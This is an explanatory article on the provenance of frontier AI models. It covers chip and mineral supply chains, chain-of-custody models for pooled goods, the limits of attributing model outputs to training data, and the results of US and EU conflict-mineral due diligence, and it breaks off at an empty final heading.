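# Tracing the provenance of frontier AI, from chips to deployment

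## What provenance means and what goes into a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Making one takes specialised chips, large amounts of electricity, trillions of words of text, people who write and grade example answers, and a training run that uses these to produce a file of numbers. Separate companies supply most of these inputs, often with suppliers of their own, and others deliver the finished model to users. The model's provenance is the record of where the inputs came from, who held them and what each holder did to them.

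Such a record is useful to several groups. An export-control office wants to know where the chips went, a publisher wants to know whether a developer trained on its books, and a hospital that buys an AI tool may want to know whom to sue if the tool fails. Other industries have kept similar records for much longer, and three of their methods may apply to AI: timber sellers' chain-of-custody accounts, electronics makers' checks on their mineral suppliers, and life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental burdens from raw material to disposal.

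### A record and a check on it

*PROV-DM* (2013), a data standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), broadly defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing or delivering something. One of its examples is a car that was designed in Japan, manufactured in Korea, shipped to Boston, sold, driven to Cambridge and serviced there. A second-hand buyer would care about most of that history.

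The standard also distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. A painter may mix paint that never reaches the canvas, and people would not normally say that the painting derives from that paint. Likewise, a developer can license a collection of text, load it, and filter out every page before training begins, in which case the licence is genuine but the model does not derive from the text.

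Traceability is the ability to follow an item back to its sources or forward to its users. It depends on documentation, which means only that someone wrote the facts down. Verification is a check of the written claim by someone independent of the party that made it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) uses the term more broadly to include checks by the developer itself. The narrower sense is more useful for provenance because so many of the records about a frontier model come from the company that built it.

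An attestation is a signed statement, by a person, a program or a chip, that something is true or that something happened. It is easily confused with verification, which checks whether the statement is true. For example, an engineer might write in the log of a training run that the company used only licensed text, then sign the log with the company's cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the log came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has altered it since. If the engineer left out a folder of pirated books, the signature would still be valid, but the log would be false.

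In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025) compare registering a signed statement to notarisation, and they warn that a signature may still verify after the signed information has turned out to be unreliable. Their design does stop the signer from secretly deleting the statement later, so a false log can serve as evidence in court against whoever signed it. The final version (Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) was published in June 2026 as an internet standards-track document.

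### Four kinds of claim

Claims about provenance concern origin, custody, process or quantity, and good evidence for one of these can be worthless for another.

An origin claim identifies the source of something, such as the mine that a batch of tantalum came from or the newspaper archive that a text came from. It needs evidence tied to that source, such as the mine's shipping papers, or a licence and a copy of the delivered files. Sometimes the thing itself carries a trace that a laboratory can test.

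Custody concerns who held an item and when. The evidence for it is an unbroken series of handovers, preferably recorded by both sides, and an identifier that stays with the item, such as a chip's serial number or a file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes). One unrecorded sale breaks the series. Mixing goods from different sources also breaks it, so industries that pool their goods have separate rules for what a seller may claim afterwards.

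Process claims are harder to verify because the wage paid to labellers, or the removal of personal data before training, usually leaves no mark on the finished product. Economists call a quality a credence property if the buyer cannot observe it even after use. To check such a claim, someone has to inspect the work while it is going on or compare the company's account with records that other parties keep, such as bank records of payments to the workers.

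Quantity claims state how many chips, how much electricity or how many words a developer used. Each claim needs a meter reading or a count, a unit, and a definition of what the total includes. These claims also give outsiders the best chance to check a developer's account, because physical totals must be consistent with one another. For example, a developer cannot have used more hours of chip time than its data centres could supply.

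### The stages, from ore to user

The chain begins with minerals. Chips and the boards under them contain silicon, copper, tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, among other materials. Miners sell to traders, who sell to smelters, which melt together metal from many mines. There are few smelters compared with the mines that supply them and the factories that use their metal, so smelting is a control point, a stage with so few firms that checking them covers most of the supply.

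The next control point is the chip. An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). Nvidia designs most of the accelerators that AI companies buy, while AMD and Google design others. These companies outsource the manufacturing. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all the leading designs from outside China, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations from news stories, press releases and company blogs, and gave TSMC the highest score of any supplier for being upstream of others.

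Packaging joins the processor to stacks of fast memory in a single module. TSMC does much of this work too, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the memory. More companies are involved after that. Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro and others build the modules into servers, distributors and resellers sell them, and an accelerator may change hands several times before it is first used.

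Data centres house the servers and supply the power and cooling. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argued in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that AI services were consolidating around the infrastructure of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Specialist operators such as Crusoe and IREN have since joined them, and some developers build their own data centres. Public authorities can hold records of a data centre's power supply. For example, the agreements that Cen and colleagues collected include one between Elon Musk's company xAI and the Mississippi environmental regulator on removing temporary turbines by July 2027.

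Training data comes from crawls of the public web, licensing deals and the developers' own users. Reddit sells access to its posts to Google and OpenAI. Labelling, in which people write, sort or grade examples for the model to learn from, has its own suppliers. Scale AI has prepared data for Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, and Meta bought 49 per cent of the company in June 2025. Cobbe and colleagues point out that even providers who own nearly every other stage may outsource labelling, often to workers in low-paid, insecure jobs in the Global South.

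A single developer usually carries out the training run. Only a small group can do this at the frontier, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few Chinese companies. Training also combines the inputs in a way that can't be undone, so nobody can take Reddit's posts, for example, back out of a finished model.

At release, the developer either publishes the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, or keeps them and sells access over the internet. Deployment involves more companies than any other stage, and a model can pass through several of them before it reaches the user. For example, Cen and colleagues recorded that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud.

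Cen and colleagues also measured how concentrated the documented relationships are. Among 740 companies dealing in computing hardware, the concentration equals that of about 18 firms of equal size. The equivalent figure is about 28 for models, among 1,204 companies, and about 38 for data, among 559. These figures are based on reported relationships and don't directly measure market share. The search also started from 36 model providers, so coverage is thinner for companies further removed from them. With those reservations, the higher concentration in hardware suggests looking there for control points.

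### Two purposes that need different records

Compute governance means steering AI through the computing power it runs on, which requires knowing who has how much of it and what they use it for. Reuel and colleagues list the location of chips and the nature of their workloads among the things nobody can yet verify well. The relevant records are chip counts, serial numbers, sites, owners, and the size and type of the jobs. Records of whether the training text infringed a copyright are not needed for this purpose.

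Accountability concerns who answers for a harm. Cobbe and colleagues describe it as an arrangement in which an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, and the forum may impose consequences. Suppose a hospital's AI tool sends home a patient who is having a heart attack. A court would want to know which version of the model was running that day, how the developer had tested it, what warnings the hospital received, and whether a company in between had altered anything. An inspector checking a country's declared computing power might need different records, such as chip serial numbers, which would not help the court.

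Different records also have different readers. A chip registry could go in confidence to one government office, but an account of a harm has to reach the injured person or a judge, which companies have more reason to resist. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping about algorithms, notes that different forums may need different information. A company that doesn't know which forum it will face cannot easily decide which records to keep.

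This knowledge also does not pass easily between companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) offers several reasons. Suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality, and some do not realise that they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when one company's component is combined with another's, so no single company's log would have contained them. The two purposes do overlap at the training run, since a record that ties a particular model to a particular cluster of chips is useful for both.

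### Why the chain is a network

Researchers have mapped the chain in several ways and found a different gap each time. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu et al., 2023) catalogues 262 datasets, models and applications and 356 dependencies among them. Its worked example is the image generator Stable Diffusion. People post pictures on the web, and the organisation LAION selects from a web crawl to make a dataset. University groups in Munich and Heidelberg and the company Runway train the model on a filtered version of that dataset, using 256 GPUs, and Stability AI builds an image editor on top. The researchers could trace this chain because its makers published the steps. OpenAI, however, disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data. Bommasani and colleagues call such assets "dark matter" because they must exist but the public knows essentially nothing about them.

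Unlike Bommasani and colleagues, who had mapped assets, Cobbe and colleagues mapped what companies do. They describe an algorithmic supply chain, in which several companies linked by flows of data together produce what the system does. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but may see nothing beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. A small survey for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford cybersecurity centre GCSCC, is consistent with this. Of the 18 people from 13 organisations who answered before a workshop, 78 per cent reported limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain.

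A company may also prefer not to know about conditions in its supply chain. In *Thinking Upstream*, Widder and Wong (2023) describe how Nike at first denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories in the 1990s, then accepted it under public pressure. They compare this to OpenAI's response in 2023 to criticism that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour filtering traumatic content. OpenAI said, in part, that a subcontractor managed the workers' pay and mental health. In earlier interviews by Widder and Dawn Nafus, some developers near the top of the chain thought their product was too general to need ethical scrutiny, while some further down felt unable to fix problems in what they had received. Widder and Wong therefore want more pressure applied further up the chain, for instance by governments that ask about data labellers' wages before buying AI systems.

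Researchers disagree about how far upstream a map should go. In *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, Attard-Frost and Widder (2024) object that many accounts, including the one by Cobbe and colleagues, follow data downstream and so leave out minerals, energy, water and hardware. They prefer the term "value chain", which also covers money and knowledge flowing back up. Their criticism of scope is fair, because a record that starts at the dataset can't be used to trace chips. The term "supply chain" is still adequate if it extends back to the ore.

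On any of these maps, the supply chain contains loops, in which "upstream" has no fixed meaning. Customers' data is used to improve the models they rent. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, add that developers increasingly train models on the output of other models, and that nobody can reliably trace a sentence back to its source because different sources can lead to the same output. Money also moves in loops. Cen and colleagues found that Microsoft invested in the Emirati company G42, a founding partner of the fund MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

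The same dataset shows that a relationship can be documented without being verified. Cen and colleagues checked 50 of their entries by hand against the source pages. Forty-five matched in every field, and one gave the wrong status for a deal. They could not check the other four, in some cases because the page had disappeared. This is a good result for the extraction, but it does not show whether the articles themselves are right. About 80 per cent of the relationships, counted month by month, rest on a single document. Where there are many documents, they may conflict. In February 2026, Nvidia was planning to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI according to some reports, and was close to a deal for roughly $20 billion according to others.

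### An invented model for the calculations

Developers publish too few figures for a full worked example, so the calculations in later sections use a hypothetical model.

The model has 200 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and the weights file stores. Its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Publishers and other owners licensed 6 trillion of these, or 30 per cent, and the developer uses the other 14 trillion without a licence agreement. The developer reserves 10,000 accelerators for 90 days, or 21.6 million accelerator-hours.

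Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations for this model. That averages about 310 trillion operations per second per accelerator over the whole reservation, well within what current chips can do. The figures are therefore consistent, but they could still be false. The reservation also gives only an upper limit on the chip time used for training, since some chips will have stood idle or done other work.

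The developer contracts with one firm for labelling, and that firm subcontracts the work to another, which pays the workers. The developer may know the second firm's name, but the workers and their pay lie at or beyond its accountability horizon.

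## Keeping track of goods that get mixed

A palm-oil refinery may pump oil from many mills into the same tank, after which nobody can tell which mill a given litre came from. Sellers pool timber, metal and electricity in similar ways, but buyers who pay extra for a certified product still want to know what they have paid for. *Chain of custody* (ISO 22095, 2020), a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sorts the possible rules for keeping track of goods into five models. For each model, it gives requirements for handling the goods and an example of what a seller may claim.

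### Five models and what a seller may say

Under the identity preserved model, goods come from a single source and stay apart from all others until they reach the buyer. In ISO's example, a shop may say that its product is lamb from farm A if every haulier, slaughterhouse and shop keeps that farm's meat separate.

The segregated model allows several sources as long as they all have the characteristic in question. A clothing maker can combine recycled fibre from different collectors and still say that a shirt contains 100 per cent recycled material, if no virgin fibre gets in. It may no longer be able to say which collector supplied the fibre.

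Controlled blending mixes material that has the characteristic with material that doesn't, in a known proportion that holds for every unit sold. In ISO's example, a juice maker mixes Dutch apple juice and Dutch pear juice so that every carton contains 50 per cent of each. The maker may print those percentages on the carton.

Mass balance requires only that the totals agree over a set period. Suppose a company takes in 40 tonnes of certified palm oil and 60 tonnes of uncertified oil. It may sell up to 40 tonnes of the mixture as "mass balance certified" and may make no sustainability claim about the rest. A labelled tonne could contain any proportion of certified oil, including none, so the wording in ISO's example is that the product "contributes to the production of certified sustainable palm oil". The company can keep track with a credit account:

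new balance = old balance + (certified input × conversion factor) − output sold with the claim

The conversion factor accounts for processing. For example, if 1.25 tonnes of refined fat make one tonne of ethylene, the factor is 0.8. The balance must never fall below zero.

Under book and claim, a producer receives a credit for each certified unit and can sell the credit to someone who never receives the unit. Whoever uses the credit to make a claim must cancel it so nobody can use it again. Renewable electricity is the usual example. The supplier generates or buys as much certified electricity as the customer uses, but the customer's power comes from the shared grid. The supplier can truthfully say it has matched the customer's consumption, but not that a wind farm powered the customer's building.

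Some buyers want the goods they receive to have the characteristic, which ISO calls an item-based expectation. Identity preserved and segregated goods meet this expectation, as does controlled blending for the stated percentage. The mass balance and book and claim models meet only a market-based expectation, which is that the market as a whole delivers the characteristic. A company may keep its supplier's model or switch to one with less physical presence of the characteristic, but not to one with more.

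The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO, 2022) prescribes wording for each model: "contains" for segregated oil, "contributes to" for mass-balance oil, and "supports" for purchases of credits. However, RSPO also permits "Contains RSPO certified palm oil (MB)" on mass-balance products, and shoppers would have to know what "MB" means to realise that the product may contain no certified oil. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), a newer part of the standard that covers mass balance, acknowledges that companies apply the model differently and that this may confuse consumers and policymakers.

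None of the five models proves that the goods had the claimed characteristic in the first place. A custody record can preserve the claim "no child labour" from farm to shop even if the farm lied. ISO also lets companies assess their own compliance if they disclose this, so a custody claim may be documented without being verified.

### Chips, electricity and computing time

The ISO standard covers materials and products but excludes services as final outputs, so it doesn't apply to rented computing time or access to an AI model over the internet. Its five chain-of-custody models are still useful by analogy.

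An accelerator is easy to track because it has a serial number and stays a separate object, so every holder can record its arrival and departure. It can therefore be identity preserved from the factory onwards. The metals inside it can't be traced to particular mines once a smelter has mixed them, which is why some mineral schemes tag bags of ore at the mine.

Grid electricity can't be separated by source, so a data centre that claims to run on renewable power normally relies on book-and-claim certificates. These matter for carbon accounts, but they don't identify the power station that served the building. A data centre with its own turbines and no grid connection is an exception, since its power has a known source.

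Accounting for computing time on a shared cluster resembles mass balance. Suppose the developer of the invented model rents capacity in a cluster of 40,000 accelerators, 10,000 of which an export-control office has inspected. The cluster's software moves jobs between chips as some fail and others become free. Over 90 days, the inspected chips can supply 21.6 million of the cluster's 86.4 million accelerator-hours. The operator could sell up to 21.6 million hours as "inspected" but couldn't promise that any one customer's job ran on an inspected chip.

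Unlike the refinery, the operator can undo this mixing in its records. If its software logs which chips ran each job, an hour of computing can have an identity-preserved record. Even without such logs, if the chips' total busy hours exceed the total for the recorded jobs, somebody ran a job that is missing from the records.

### Why training data cannot be labelled like palm oil

Before training, text is easier to track than oil because a developer can store a newspaper's archive as a separate file, record its hash and later show that the file has not changed.

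Training ends this separation. The software takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The size and direction of each adjustment depend on the current weights, which depend on every earlier batch. The effect of a licensed page processed on day 60 therefore depends on the unlicensed pages processed in the previous 59 days, and the final weights cannot be split into separate contributions from each page.

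If the developer of the invented model applied the palm-oil rule anyway, it would label 30 per cent of the model's answers "made from licensed data", because owners licensed 6 trillion of the 20 trillion training tokens. But the same 200 billion parameters would produce the labelled and unlabelled answers, and all 20 trillion tokens shaped those parameters, so the developer could move the label from one answer to another without making it any more or less true.

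Palm oil in a shared tank is just as thoroughly mixed, but its mass-balance label has some meaning because the refinery uses up a credit for each tonne it labels. Text doesn't get used up, so the developer would have to choose a conversion factor, the number of output tokens it may label for each licensed token, and nothing about the model determines what that number should be. With a factor of one, the developer would run out of credits after labelling 6 trillion tokens. If it sold 50 trillion tokens of answers in a year and labelled 30 per cent of them, it would need a factor of 2.5, and the factor would have to keep rising for as long as the model stayed in service.

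The label on palm oil also reflects a purchase from a certified grower, so demand for labelled oil leads to more such purchases. Under a flat-fee licence, publishers receive the same sum however many labelled answers the developer sells. A royalty on each labelled answer would tie their income to sales, and the developer could then truthfully say that publishers were paid for each one. But a customer who wanted an answer free of unlicensed material still could not get one.

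The developer can still make some claims about the whole model, such as that 30 per cent of its 20 trillion training tokens were under licence. This is like the list of ingredients on the juice carton, except that the percentage does not apply to each answer the model gives. If the licensed text were mostly medical journals, it would probably matter a great deal to an answer about heart disease and very little to one about football.

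A developer can also say that it used nothing from a particular publisher. That claim covers every answer the model gives, but proving it requires a complete record of the training text, including copies of the publisher's articles on other websites. Even if the claim is true, the model may have learned the same things from other sources. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small model on Wikipedia, removed the sentences that supported the facts it had learned, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The first model had learned about 660 of the tested facts, and the second failed on only 261 of these. Their filter missed some spellings and kept many mentions of very common names, so the share of facts the second model still learned is probably somewhat inflated.

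If the developer trained only on the 6 trillion licensed tokens, it could make the stronger claim that all the model's training text was licensed. This would fit the segregated model of custody. Sindlinger and colleagues' other models came close to this because they used Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and permissively licensed text. But if some of the "licensed" text came from another AI model with mixed training data, the developer couldn't make the claim under ISO's rule against moving back up.

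### Dividing the credit by influence

One objection is that nobody needs to separate the sources physically if researchers can estimate how much each one influenced an answer. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) explain why creators would want such estimates in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*. A writer builds a reputation as an expert only if readers learn whose work they are reading, and people who lose both income and recognition may stop publishing.

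*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines training-data attribution as an estimate of what a model would have produced if one training example had been removed or given more or less weight. The direct method is to retrain the model without a source and compare the results. However, removing one source at a time can mislead when sources overlap. If two newspapers reported the same event, removing either one might change nothing, so neither would get credit.

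Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint product fairly, avoid this by testing each source in every combination with the others. Suppose ten publishers supplied the invented model's licensed text. They form 1,024 combinations, and each needs its own training run that also includes the 14 trillion unlicensed tokens. On the developer's 10,000 accelerators, this would take more than 200 years. Researchers can test a sample of the combinations instead, but each run still takes most of the compute of a frontier training run. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes the retraining that such methods generally require as infeasible for even moderately sized models.

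Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. In the form that Sindlinger and colleagues use, the influence of a training example z on an output q is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's prediction error, and ∇L gives the direction in which changing the weights changes the error on each text fastest. H, the Hessian, is a table of how the error curves when any two weights change together. For the invented model it would have 4 × 10²² entries, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which rarely happens with large models.

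Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations of influence functions on cases with a known answer. They trained one model with a set of sentences and another without it, and kept only the questions that the first got right and the second got wrong. They then checked whether the influence scores picked out the removed sentences. For facts, at most 35 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and the figure was 26 per cent for the model trained on Wikipedia. The best results for grammar ranged from 30 to 86 per cent. Influence functions did worst on words like "himself", where a keyword search found the right sentences every time. Elsewhere, keyword search did no better than the best influence method.

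These figures partly understate how well the methods work. Many of the other high-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself", and models do learn from such indirect evidence. But this makes it harder to say what a correct division of credit would be. The largest training set in the experiment had 5.6 billion tokens, about 3,600 times fewer than the invented model's, so it is unclear whether the results hold at larger scale. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ruis and colleagues on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which the documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

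Credit also depends on the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as overlapping words or the model's internal states, agreed moderately. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and varied with the task. A publisher's share could therefore depend heavily on which method its contract named. According to *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), the choice of method will probably shape who gets paid for AI-generated music. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, found with a very small model that a developer's later training can shift credit away from the authors.

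Retraining would be the natural way to settle such disagreements, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the data. For a frontier model, attribution can at most help an investigator who already has the training data find pages worth examining. This fits the view in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that attribution's distinctive use is explanation. An investigator can't use it to certify that 12 per cent of an answer came from a particular newspaper, and outsiders can't attempt the calculation while commercial developers keep their training data secret.

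A publisher and a developer could still agree to divide a pool of royalties by attribution scores, and the division would be binding even if the scores were inaccurate. Wührl and colleagues point out that a blanket licence may meet some financial aims without fine-grained tracing. Crediting individual authors is harder, unless the system looks up documents when it receives a question. It can then list those documents as sources, although weights shaped by all the training data still produce the wording.

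The table gives the strongest custody model that seems workable for each input.

| Input | Strongest workable custody model | What the model leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Identity preserved, by serial number | Which mines supplied its metals, whether a holder hid a sale, what the chip is computing |
| Grid electricity | Book and claim | Which power station supplied the data centre |
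| Time on a shared cluster | Mass balance, or identity preserved if the operator logs the chips used for each job | What the job computed |
| Text before training | Identity preserved, by hash | Whether the seller held the rights, whether the developer trained on the text |
| Mixed text, after training | Controlled blending, for the list of inputs only | Which sources shaped a given answer |
| Licensed text only, after training | Segregated | Whether the developer also used text that it did not list |

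## What mineral due diligence requires and what it achieved

Tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold are all used in AI hardware. Regulators call them conflict minerals because armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) make money from the mines, for example by charging diggers for access or taxing the ore. A chip designer that wants to avoid funding these groups can't trace its metal to a mine once a smelter has mixed it. The usual substitute is due diligence, a company's continuing duty to find, reduce and report risks among its suppliers. The company must find out which smelters its suppliers use and whether those smelters check their ore, but it doesn't have to prove where each gram came from.

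### From company policy to smelter audit

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published guidance on mineral due diligence in 2011. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimates that 94 per cent of the companies that investigated the source of their minerals in 2023 used the OECD's method. The method has five steps, and AMD's *Conflict Minerals Report* (May 2026) shows how a designer of AI accelerators applies them.

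A company first sets up a management system, with a written policy, staff to carry it out and a channel for complaints. AMD buys no raw metal and outsources all its manufacturing, so its policy requires its direct suppliers to do their own due diligence and to require the same of their suppliers.

The second step is to identify risks. Each year AMD sends these suppliers a standard questionnaire about the metals in their products and the smelters that processed them. It then looks for red flags at each smelter, such as a missing audit or credible evidence that the smelter buys conflict minerals.

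Third, the company responds to what it has found. It can press a smelter to improve or tell its supplier to stop using that smelter. AMD found "a small number" of non-compliant smelters in 2025 and reports that its suppliers had removed them by the first quarter of 2026. Stopping all purchases from a region is a cruder response, and the OECD's *Due diligence essentials for responsible minerals* (2026) advises against it. Tantalum from central Africa still reaches the world market when cautious buyers stay away, and those buyers then depend on fewer countries.

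The fourth step is an independent audit of due diligence at the smelters and refiners, and the fifth is a public report every year.

The audit takes place at the smelter partly because there are fewer smelters than mines or suppliers. A Congolese official told GAO that the DRC alone has 4,000 to 5,000 mines for these four minerals, and a manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers spread over many tiers. AMD's worldwide list of smelters and refiners has 219 entries. One audit can also serve every company downstream, so AMD and Nvidia don't each have to send inspectors to the same plant in Malaysia. And the smelter is the last place where ore arrives with papers from a particular mine or trader.

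The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry association with more than 400 member companies in 2023, runs the main audit programme. Outside auditors examine a smelter's management and purchasing, and RMI lists the smelter as "conformant" if it passes. For ore from central Africa, much of the evidence comes from "bag-and-tag" schemes. An agent at an approved mine bags the ore and attaches a numbered tag, which stays with the bag until export. The smelter audit therefore depends on records that other people made at the mine.

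### One law for manufacturers and another for importers

Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and that make, or hire others to make, products that need any of the four minerals. It covers AMD and Nvidia, but not a chip start-up that files no reports with the SEC.

A covered company must make a reasonable inquiry into whether its minerals came from the DRC or a neighbouring country. If the minerals may have come from there and are not scrap, the SEC's rule requires due diligence and a longer report. The law doesn't forbid buying minerals from an armed group. The journalist Kavanagh explains in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that discovers such a purchase only has to report it.

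The courts and SEC staff have since weakened these duties. In 2014 an appeals court held that forcing companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then advised that a company needs an independent audit of its report only if it chooses to call a product conflict free. GAO found that seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 had submitted such an audit. In 2017 the staff added that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the due diligence report. That advice doesn't bind the commission, which could still enforce the full rule.

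The law firm Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms that the filing duty and the 2017 relief were both still in place in May 2026. CDX's *U.S. Congress* (2026), a notice from March 2026, reports that the House of Representatives has passed H.R. 7085, which would repeal the filing duty, and that the bill has gone to the Senate.

The European Union's Regulation 2017/821 has applied since January 2021. It covers companies that import the ores or metals themselves above set yearly amounts, and applies to conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere in the world. Importers must follow the OECD's steps and have an outside auditor check their work. A metal importer is exempt from the audit if it shows that every smelter in its supply chain has passed one. National authorities inspect importers' records and order importers to correct any breaches. Each member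 state sets its own rules on penalties.

The EU regulation is stricter about audits, but it doesn't cover finished goods. A German company that imports tin to make solder may have duties under it, while a company that imports 10,000 finished accelerators has none. The American law is therefore the more useful source of public records on AI hardware, despite its weaker enforcement.

### What AMD and Nvidia can establish

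AMD lists 219 smelters and refiners in its filing, including PowerX and Luna Smelter in Rwanda. It reports that 16 are known to source from the DRC or its neighbours, and that all 16 conform to the audit standards. Another 37 process recycled metal or scrap. AMD reports that 95 per cent of the facilities "participated" in RMI's programme, but this includes smelters that have only filled in the documents and scheduled a visit, so the share that has passed an audit may be lower.

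The list is probably too long as well. Some suppliers name every smelter they use for any customer, so the list may include plants that never handled metal for an AMD chip. For countries of origin, AMD relies on data that RMI publishes only for groups of countries. AMD therefore lists nearly 90 places the minerals may have come from, including Luxembourg and Malta. A buyer of an AMD accelerator can learn that its tantalum probably passed through one or more of 33 smelters in 11 countries, but not which smelters, or which mine the ore came from.

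Nvidia's position is similar. NVIDIA's *Form SD* (2025), which covers 2024, reports that all 130 direct suppliers Nvidia asked replied, and that they named up to 246 facilities. Of these, 211 had passed an audit, three were being audited, and five had recently lost their status. The other 27 had stopped operating or turned out not to be smelters. Nvidia identified 39 facilities that sourced from the DRC region and concluded that it could not determine the origin of all its minerals. It also states that it has "no independent means" of checking where a smelter's ore came from, and that the information it relies on may be subject to fraud.

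These results are typical. GAO drew a random sample of 100 filings from 2023, so its estimates for all filers are accurate to within about 10 percentage points. After due diligence, 62 per cent of companies still could not say whether their minerals came from the DRC region. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* review of the 2022 filings put the figure at 53 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 15 per cent could say whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of them said no. Companies have little reason to disclose such financing, so these answers should not be taken as evidence that it did not occur.

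Suppliers' answers are one weak point. About 43 per cent of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate replies, and 42 per cent of those that surveyed their suppliers did not hear back from all of them. Smelters may also keep their sources secret for commercial reasons.

Another problem is that the companies that need to comply help design the checks. They make up most of RMI's membership, and a committee of members has the final say over its risk-assessment tool. Apple first developed the tool, which covers 32 issues, from child labour to land rights. A company rates itself on each issue, and nobody independent checks the rating. On human rights, it can choose "fully meets" after publicly committing itself to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, even if it hasn't put them into practice.

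Such tools may leave a company further from its suppliers than the law intended. An employee can collect the questionnaires, compare them with RMI's list and file the report without learning anything about conditions at a mine. The company can still show that it followed the accepted procedure. This criticism applies less to the smelter audits, in which outsiders visit the plant. Some companies also do more than the forms require. NVIDIA reports that it has contacted over 100 smelters directly since 2013 to urge them to accept an audit.

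### Violence after 2010

Congress hoped that disclosure would reduce armed groups' income and pressure them to stop fighting. GAO tested this with records of violent events in eastern DRC from July 2004 to December 2022. It compared the territories that the law was likely to affect most with the rest, before and after July 2010. The "most affected" territories were those in three provinces where the Congolese president banned mining from September 2010 to March 2011, plus those with a mine on a US State Department map of conflict mining. GAO controlled for lasting differences between territories, region-wide events in a given month, and changes in mineral prices, rainfall and nearby violence.

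GAO found no sign that the law had reduced violence. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the chance of at least one violent event in a month rose 43 to 95 per cent above its level before the law. GAO found no similar rise around mines for the other three minerals. A separate analysis compared eight neighbouring countries with statistical stand-ins built from other countries' data and found that the law had probably made no difference there.

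Three academic studies that GAO reviewed found that violence increased. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017) studied the period before 2013 and found that armed groups had become more likely to loot and to attack civilians. They suggest that groups turned to robbery after losing their income from the mines. Nik Stoop and colleagues (2018) found more battles, looting and attacks on civilians in territories with an average number of gold mines. Jeffrey Bloem (2023) found that the probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016. The number of workers at the tantalum, tin and tungsten mines in Bloem's data fell by 42 to 51 per cent, and Bloem suggests that some of the miners who lost their jobs joined armed groups.

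Gold is the most likely reason for the shift. It is valuable for its weight and easy to melt, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the American law doesn't apply. Legal export is also expensive. In 2021 the non-governmental organisation IMPACT estimated that taxes and transport cost 12 or 19 per cent of the value of gold from small mines, depending on the province. An armed group that could no longer easily sell tantalum had good reason to move to a gold mine.

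The evidence against a reduction in violence is strong, but the estimated size of the increase is much less certain, as is the share caused by the American law. The Congolese ban came two months after the law and hit many of the same territories, so the data can't cleanly separate their effects. The rebel group M23, which UN experts say has Rwandan support, also fought in North Kivu, one of the three provinces. GAO's controls for past and nearby violence may not fully remove that effect. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods and findings, and GAO made changes that did not materially alter the results.

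### Whether tracing improved

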